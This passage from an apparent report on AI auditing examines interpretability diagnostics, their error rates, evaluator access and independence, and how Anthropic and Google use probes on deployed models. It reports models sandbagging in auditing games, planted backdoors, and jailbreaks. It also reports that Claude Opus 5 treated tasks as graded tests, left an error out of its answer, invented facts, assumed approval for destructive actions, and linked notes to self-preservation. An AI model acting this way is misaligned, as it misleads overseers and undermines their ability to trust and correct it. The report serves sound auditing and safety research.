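Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other versions, it could also use a tool up to five times to read Gemma's activations. It could not edit the prompt or steer Gemma, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

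The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. They used 1,294 claims and repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
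|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The predictors did use the tools' output. After reading the natural language descriptions, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. A test with only one kind of edit would have shown a large gain or loss, depending on the kind.

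Supporters of these tools often value them for suggesting explanations that a person can check. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a baseline for this use. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four odd behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain, including the Russian replies to English prompts, and asked the models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A tool adds little by suggesting a cause that a language model would have suggested without it.

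The study acknowledges an important limit. Anyone who can run the model can check these claims by editing the prompt, but auditors most need white-box tools when no such check exists. For instance, there may be no single edit that settles whether a model privately recognises that it is being tested. The tools might do better on such questions, but their failure on questions with known answers makes them harder to trust when the answer is unknown.

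### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same kinds of tools had helped auditors find planted faults. A planted fault often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. If a model secretly trained to protect the word "gold" is answering a question about the weather, the concept of gold stands out. A naturally occurring error usually comes from the prompt itself, so the relevant concept is hard to distinguish from the many others that belong there.

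In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how conspicuous planted faults can be. They ran random web text through 33 models with planted properties and through the same models before the planting, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference over the first few words often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary".

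An agent that could see these differences did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The researchers suspect the trace comes from training on a lot of text about a single subject. When they mixed in unrelated text, most of the trace disappeared.

Szablewski and colleagues then varied the training systematically. They trained two small models to show three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food whenever the conversation turned to eating. They adjusted their seven training methods so that each habit appeared about equally often whichever method they used. Any difference in detection should then come mainly from the training method.

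The training method made a large difference to how hard the habit was to detect. The habit was often among the hardest to detect when the researchers added it during a normal stage of the model's original training. They also trained other models on the answers of models that already had the habit. An activation oracle led to the right answer in 16.3% of cases for these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated text, which had worked for Minder and colleagues, made detection harder in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. A training method that hid the habit well in one of the small models did not always do so in the other.

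The best results also depended on comparing the model with a version from before the habit was planted. An auditor of a commercial model may not have such a version, or it may already contain the fault.

This evidence suggests that success rates from auditing games often overstate how well diagnostics find natural faults, but it does not prove that they always do. The habits that Szablewski and colleagues studied were harmless, and the models were very small. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models to defeat the auditors, which may have made sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. A model that sandbags without being trained to might also reveal its plan in its written reasoning. A regulator can't correct the success rates by subtracting a fixed percentage, but it can ask for results on faults planted in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues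 recommend, and pay most attention to the worst result.

### Comparing costly tools with cheap ones

A diagnostic with a high success rate may still do no better than a simpler tool. For example, a conventional text classifier matched Rakuten's probe. For sparse autoencoders, the usual simpler baseline is a linear probe.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, compared how well the two detect harmful requests. They expected sparse autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn patterns that hold only in the training set. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) and new kinds of harmless requests that looked dangerous.

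Linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse with the autoencoder's reconstruction than with the original activations. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

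The autoencoder did help in preparing the experiment. Its features showed that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, and the researchers removed these differences before training the probes, which might otherwise have learned to recognise the formatting. Smith and colleagues thought simpler methods could probably have found the problem too. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but to keep using them to explore unexplained faults.

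Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Sparse autoencoders outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished once they found a strong baseline. If a vendor reports only the datasets on which its tool did better, a regulator will be misled in the same way. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete data and reporting failures too.

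One reason for the weak results may be that autoencoders miss most features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, whose random control the previous section described, also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team at Google DeepMind has responded to such doubts by testing its methods on tasks with a measurable result and trying simple methods first.

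A cheap baseline can also expose a problem in the way auditors use a tool. For *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. In one version it received highlighted text and notes on the passage. In another it received internal evidence from a second model, including autoencoder features. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5:

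| Score | Text and notes | Internal evidence | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.68 | 4.60 | Higher |
| Claims tied to the passage | 4.52 | 3.25 | Higher |
| Misuse of evidence | 1.00 | 2.50 | Lower |

Yoo then secretly replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different case. The auditor cited the replacement almost as often. In 39 of the 60 reports, reviewers found the conclusions largely correct but the use of evidence seriously wrong, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could find the answers by reading the passage, so the task did not favour internal evidence. But the swap is a useful check for any diagnostic, because if an auditor reaches the same conclusion with another case's results, the diagnostic has not contributed to it.

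### What the error rates mean in use

Even when a diagnostic has low, well-tested error rates, most of its alarms can be false if the base rate is low, meaning that the fault is rare among the cases examined.

Suppose a company screens a million messages, and one in 1,000 contains personal data. That makes 1,000 messages with personal data and 999,000 without. With a sensitivity of 90%, the probe flags 900 of the 1,000. With a specificity of 99%, it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000, or 9,990. Of 10,890 flags, only 900 are right, which is about 8%. In general:

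share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The next table applies the same probe to a million messages at different base rates.

| Messages with personal data | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
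| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |

A laboratory test would not reveal this problem if half the test messages contained personal data, because almost all the flags would be right. If only 1 in 1,000 messages contained personal data, the probe would need a specificity of about 99.91% for half its flags to be right.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the software only masks a few words, a false alarm does little harm. If an employee spends two minutes on each flagged message, the company needs about 363 hours of work to find 900 real cases. The company could run a second test on the flagged messages before employees review them. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 810 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 89% would be right, but overall sensitivity would fall to 81%. Two similar probes will often be wrong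 about the same messages, though, and in that case the second test would help much less.

### How many trials a claim needs

An examiner also has to know how far she can trust the error rates themselves. Suppose a probe really misses 1% of personal data. The chance that it makes no mistake on a single item is 0.99, and the chance that it makes none on n independent items is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times:

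0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which first holds at n = 299

A probe with a miss rate of 1% or more would get through 299 items without a mistake less than 5% of the time. An examiner who sees no mistakes in 299 items can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If she sees one mistake, she needs 473 items to make the same claim. To claim a rate below 0.1%, she needs 2,995 items without a mistake.

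These numbers apply separately to misses and false alarms. To test for misses, she needs 299 messages that contain personal data. If 1 in 1,000 messages contains personal data, she would have to collect and label about 299,000 real messages to find that many. She could use artificial messages instead, but the result would hold only for artificial messages.

The trials must also be independent. If a language model writes 299 messages that differ only in the telephone number, the probe will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, and she will learn little more than she would from one message.

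### Why faults in whole models are harder to measure

A company can collect a million messages, but there are only a few dozen advanced models, and many of them are closely related. The 56 models in AuditBench are also a small sample. If a diagnostic found the planted fault in all of them, an examiner could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses less than about 5% of such faults. Even that claim would be too optimistic, because the models have only 14 different behaviours among them and share one base model, so the trials are not independent. Running the agent 16 times on each model gives a better estimate for that model but does not add models to the sample.

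The results of the sandbagging game are even less certain. The blue team wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first phase, but even an auditor who correctly passes 63% of benign models would wrongly flag three out of three about one time in 20. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from a single blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game.

The base rate, meaning the share of models that have the fault, is also unknown. If a diagnostic for hidden backdoors had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, then 90% of its alarms would be right if half of all models had a backdoor, but only about 16% would be right if one model in 50 had one. Without the base rate, a regulator can't say how likely it is that a flagged model has the fault.

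Examiners can get larger samples by asking narrower questions. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 1,294 checkable claims from a single model because each claim concerned one behaviour and one edit. A developer can also plant several known faults in copies of the model under audit and count how many the diagnostic finds. This avoids relying on results from a different model, but the planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

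Neither approach resolves cases where a diagnostic flags the original model but the examiner can't find an input that triggers the behaviour. A failed search doesn't rule out the fault, so researchers can't count the case as either a success or an error. They also can't classify the result when the diagnostic passes a faulty model and nobody investigates further.

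## Getting access to the model and keeping the evaluator independent

An outside examiner needs the developer's permission to measure a diagnostic's error rates on a commercial model. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights secret, so they decide what she can see, for how long, and often what she can publish. If she finds no fault, the model may be sound, but she may also have had too little access or too much to lose by offending the company.

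### What each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues match common audit techniques to the access each one needs. The table applies the same approach to the diagnostics described earlier.

| The developer provides | The examiner can run |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Counterfactual input tests, LIME and SHAP; also a reading of the chain of thought if the developer shows it in full |
| Output probabilities | The same tests with fewer repetitions |
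| Further training on the examiner's data | Training that restores abilities the model is hiding |
| Activations to read | Linear probes and sparse autoencoders |
| Gradients, and activations to read and change | Patching, circuits, steering, and automated searches for inputs that cause a failure |
| Full weights | All of these on her own computers, plus tools that need copies of the model, such as natural language autoencoders |
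| Training data and records | Checks that trace a fault to its source |

Output probabilities are useful because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose a model answers a question with a certain forbidden sentence once in 10,000 replies. An examiner who sees only the replies would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. With the probabilities, she can calculate the sentence's likelihood in a single run, but only if she already knows its wording.

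People often call partial access "grey-box", but the term has no fixed meaning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts further training on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues list it with the white-box techniques. A standard would be clearer if it listed the operations the evaluator may perform.

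Training records can matter as much as the weights. An outside evaluator with only the weights might have found a clue to why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, but would not have found the faulty training data that confirmed the cause.

### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box examiner is limited to sampling outputs and can't test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the examiner doesn't know whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if an attacker can get past the filter.

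Several of the most effective black-box attacks also began as white-box ones. Researchers used the gradients of an open model to find text that broke its safeguards, then tried the same text on closed models such as GPT-4. The text looks like nonsense to people, so someone writing test prompts by hand would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Internal evidence might even help show that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. If a classifier could not tell from the activations whether a user had called herself conservative or liberal, it would be less likely that the model was adapting its answers to her politics. However, a better classifier might be able to tell.

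Experiments since 2024 only partly support the case for deeper access. White-box tools added little in AuditBench and in the test on naturally occurring behaviour, but further training exposed a sandbagging model that prompts and probes had missed. A developer can allow this kind of training without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did for customers of GPT-3.5.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can create false confidence and that early practices tend to become norms. They want audit reports to disclose the access and methods behind each result. This disclosure would help readers even if white-box tools turn out to add little.

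### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have reasons to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator may be able to infer parts of a model's design from output probabilities, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator who also works for competitors may unintentionally pass on what she has learned. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists a lower risk of this kind as an advantage of black-box access.

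Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater threat to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

Tests can also cause accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations that outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran with reduced safeguards. An evaluator who asks for a model without its usual safeguards therefore needs a well-isolated test environment as well as a confidentiality agreement.

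Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The model may change during the test, so that the evaluator examines a version the company never sells. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden.

### What the Code of Practice grants

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the level of model access open. Under Appendix 3.4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories give evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities), chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

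In practice, the company initially decides what access is appropriate, and it must consider security risks. An evaluator who wants activations will need to name the diagnostic and explain why it suits the risk being evaluated.

Appendix 3.5 commits signatories to using qualified external evaluators in addition to their own staff, and to giving them adequate access, information and time on the same terms as staff. A signatory may do without external evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

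The company also needs no external evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This exception could let a model with a hidden fault avoid external evaluation. A weaker model might contain a backdoor that the reference model lacks, and a company that has not looked for the backdoor would not know of this difference.

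After release, Measure 3.5 gives independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and the chains of thought of both. The measure does not list activations or gradients, so an evaluator with only this access could run counterfactual tests but not a probe, unless the company had published the weights.

The measure also protects evaluators from legal or technical retaliation for testing a model and publishing the findings, provided they follow rules such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. It must not train its models on the evaluators' prompts without permission, so the evaluators can reuse their tests.

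Charnock and colleagues propose a more concrete reading of "appropriate". They say black-box access with basic information matches the Code's definition of best practice, and grey-box access with more detail matches the state of the art. They place white-box access beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on closed models. This reasoning could become circular. Companies that refuse white-box access help keep it out of the state of the art, and can then cite the state of the art to justify refusing.

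### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators have often had much less time than the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. OpenAI, however, said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates.

Companies have also controlled what evaluators could examine and publish. METR (2025), a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. OpenAI set guidelines for a deliberately narrow review, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

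METR obtained better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies shared their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought, and had no right to approve the final report. Each company could still redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any of that information for release. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to the assessment.

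### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and question the people who work on it, so they may learn of faults that tests of the finished model would miss.

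Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees receive office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

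METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Without the architecture, an examiner would find it hard to trace a circuit, because she needs to know which components exist and how they connect. She could still use a probe if the company supplied the activations.

Staffing is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners in large banks.

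OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
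- **Transluce** spends six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which helped to build the Rakuten probe, analyses model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

Goodfire's agreement gives an outside organisation the kind of access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. But the blogger compares the arrangement to contract work because the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire also plans to publish some of those findings.

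The blogger argues that the four agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can speak only to certain people and are not checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI cannot demand redactions from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

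Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

### Levels of audit assurance

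An auditor with a few weeks of black-box access and one with years of internal access could both report finding no evidence of a fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence such a statement deserves. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 to develop audits of frontier AI.

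| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus logits and chains of thought | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, with some use of internals | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
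| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus checks on hardware and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1, she largely accepts what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she repeats some of the company's internal tests and can discover whether it reported only the favourable results, but she still assumes that it is not actively deceiving her. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect even sophisticated deception.

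A standard that required a probe would probably call for an AAL-2 audit, because the auditor needs access to the model's activations. Brundage and colleagues reserve comprehensive interpretability research for AAL-3. A high assurance level cannot make up for a poor diagnostic, so an audit report should give the diagnostic's error rates as well as the assurance level.

### White-box tests without handing over the weights

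A developer can run white-box tests for an examiner while the weights stay on its own servers. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which the auditor first develops her tests on mock versions of the model and data. For a sandbagging probe, this might work as follows:

1. The developer gives the examiner a mock model with the same structure as the real one but different weights.
2. She writes code that trains and tests a probe, and corrects any errors by running it on the mock model.
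3. She sends the code and labelled examples to the developer, whose servers train the probe again on the real model's activations. A probe fitted to the mock model would probably not work on the real one.
4. The developer checks that the results do not reveal the weights and returns the probe's scores.

The check in step 4 can lead to disputes. Casper and colleagues explain that a small subset of the weights may be safe to share, while certain products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. They recommend a procedure for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

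The examiner also has to trust the developer. The developer could adapt the model to her test cases if it sees them, or run her code on a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer cannot observe the tests. At AAL-2, the examiner also uses statistical signatures to check whether the model she examined is the one in use.

Secure enclaves could protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can process confidential data without revealing it to either party. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried them with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small, non-production systems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. Charnock and colleagues caution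 that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably for large computations.

An examiner can also work in a secure room at the company, where she could follow up an unexpected result at once instead of sending a new request, though travel and supervision add to the cost. Other fields have precedents for this. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. In company mergers, "clean teams" read confidential documents but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

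### Who pays and who selects the evaluator

Even an examiner with full access may hesitate to report a fault if the company pays her or decides whether to invite her back. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

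According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent and must not, for instance, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Anthropic evidently does not apply the funding condition to every partner.

An evaluator who also sells diagnostics can have a different conflict of interest. If a standard required a probe that she sells, she would gain from results that made it look reliable, so an independent body would need to measure the probe's error rates.

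Financial auditing has rules for many of these problems, and Brundage and colleagues propose adapting them. The fee should not depend on the result, as Illinois already requires for its audits. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, and people who move between a developer and an audit firm should wait before working on that developer's audits. Audit firms should keep their audits strictly separate from any consulting.

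A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client would be harder to adopt. Other fields often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, but the Code's drafters expected its systemic-risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of clients.

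Under these rules, the company could still choose its auditor. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all developers and assign the evaluators itself, though it would need enough expertise to judge their methods. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into how to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they already require that the payment come from a source other than the audited company.

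They also want an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version could accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly.

Under international auditing standards, financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors likewise draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If an evaluator asks for activations to look for a backdoor and does not get them, she should therefore report that she could not complete the test, rather than that she found no backdoor.

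## Diagnostics already used on deployed models

Developers can examine their own models without anyone's permission, and they have done most of the diagnostic work on commercial models. Some diagnostics now run on live traffic, while others help researchers investigate a model before release or after an incident. Outside evaluators did the work in only one of the five main cases below, METR's investigation. In the other four, the developer or the tool's seller reported the results.

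### Finding personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten uses a probe to identify which words to filter out of customers' messages as personal data. The probe reads the activations of a separate model with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B, so Rakuten needed no access to its main model's internal activations. A company that rents its chatbot from a developer with secret weights could do the same.

Goodfire says the probe costs 15 to 500 times less to run than language models that judge the messages about equally well. If such a model cost $5,000 for a million messages, the probe would cost between $10 and about $330. But language models are expensive, so the conventional text classifier, which did as well as the probe or better, is a more demanding comparison.

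The main argument for building the probe on sparse autoencoder features is Goodfire's finding that such probes carried over from artificial to real messages much better than other probes did. A company that is allowed to train on real messages might not see this advantage. Autoencoder features also sometimes do worse than raw activations, including at detecting personal data, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell.

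An outsider can check only part of these results. Anyone can download Llama and repeat the method on artificial messages, but the real messages are confidential, and the seller and its customer wrote the report together. An auditor could check the results on real messages by having people label a fresh random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

### Screening for misuse at Anthropic and Google

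Anthropic and Google, which have full access to their own models, have built probes that look for signs of misuse in conversations.

Anthropic describes a two-stage system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier because the two pick up different signals. Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment, which normally means that software processes real traffic but its verdicts do not affect users.

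Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computing costs. The United Nations University (UNU) reports in its summary of the system that the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The rest need no further check. A false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, so the developers can set a low threshold and miss fewer exchanges that should be flagged.

UNU also reports that the system needs 40 times less computation than Anthropic's previous classifiers. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a 5.4-fold reduction, but that figure appears to describe a version in which small classifiers did the first screening. A regulator needs to know which version each figure describes.

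The same abstract reports that the system refused 0.036% of production traffic, or 360 exchanges in a million. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so this is an upper limit on wrongful refusals. The figure does not measure how many harmful exchanges got through, which the developers tested with more than 560,000 queries from people trying to defeat the system. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Under that criterion, an attack that obtained seven full answers would not count as a failure of the system.

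*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared probes with other detectors. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. Retraining the main model's final layer gave better results than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. The probe was less accurate than the retrained layer, but it needs so little computation that it can run on all traffic.

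Kramár and colleagues at Google built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They thank a team called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to production versions of Gemini.

These systems inform a decision about each exchange, and companies keep adjusting how strict they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the company has temporarily widened its safety margin in cybersecurity while it works to reduce false positives. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing of Claude Fable 5.2 than with the previous version. An error rate measured in September may therefore be out of date by November. Outsiders can attack the complete system and count what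 gets through, but they need the company's logs to measure the probe's own errors.

### Examining Claude before release

Anthropic has also used white-box diagnostics to study the much broader question of whether a model's internal processing differs from what it writes. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools it had experimented with. By the summer of 2026, it was running natural language autoencoders on large numbers of transcripts.

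Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, explains the procedure. An automated investigator based on Claude used a transcript and descriptions of the model's activations to look for places where the activations seemed to contradict the written reasoning or contain information missing from the visible text. Claude then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the result.

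Six themes stood out. According to the descriptions, the model:

- treated tasks as tests with a grader to satisfy;
- registered that an action was destructive or outside the task while carrying it out;
- recognised attempts to manipulate it without mentioning them;
- registered that facts it was inventing were invented;
- associated writing notes for later sessions with self-preservation;
- assumed that the user had approved a destructive action when nobody had.

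In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. Its final answer gave the double-counted total and left out the note.

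An auditor could have found the error without using activations, by comparing the written reasoning with the answer. The descriptions added a possible cause. The auditor could test that cause by stating in the prompt that no one will grade the work, running the task many times, and counting how often the note is missing.

These findings do not show how common any of the six themes is. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning, and the activations came from an earlier version of the model than the one it released. Anthropic reports neither the number of transcripts under each theme nor an error rate for the descriptions. Claude models also did the investigating and grouping, so they may share the same blind spots.

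Anthropic checked for sandbagging with a black-box method that needed fewer resources. A grading model read 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and gave 18 of them more than the minimum score for concern. In 16 of the 18, the model had found a way to gain extra points and declined to use it. Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have changed the results.

Even if the grader missed nothing and the transcripts were independent, 850 clean transcripts would support only the claim that fewer than about 0.4% involve sandbagging. The grader could also miss a model that underperformed without writing anything suspicious, and most of the transcripts came from versions of the model other than the final one.

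### Detecting whether Claude recognises a test

As an outside check, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the behaviour of a pre-release version of Opus 5, with access to its full chain of thought. In 9.8% of runs of one evaluation and 2.8% of another, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Yet when the institute asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. The institute could not be confident that good results would carry over to real use, because a model might recognise a test and act on that without saying so.

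Activations could help answer this question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes finding signs of test awareness in evaluation transcripts even when the models almost never mentioned it. The company found such signs in less than 1% of real conversations. The contrast suggests that the tool detects something about tests, but its sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from it, because nobody has an independent record of when the model recognised a test.

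In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The model's deceptive behaviour then rose more sharply than it had in earlier generations. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model.

Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it draws on interpretability research alongside monitoring and outside tests.

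### How the findings affect Anthropic's risk assessment

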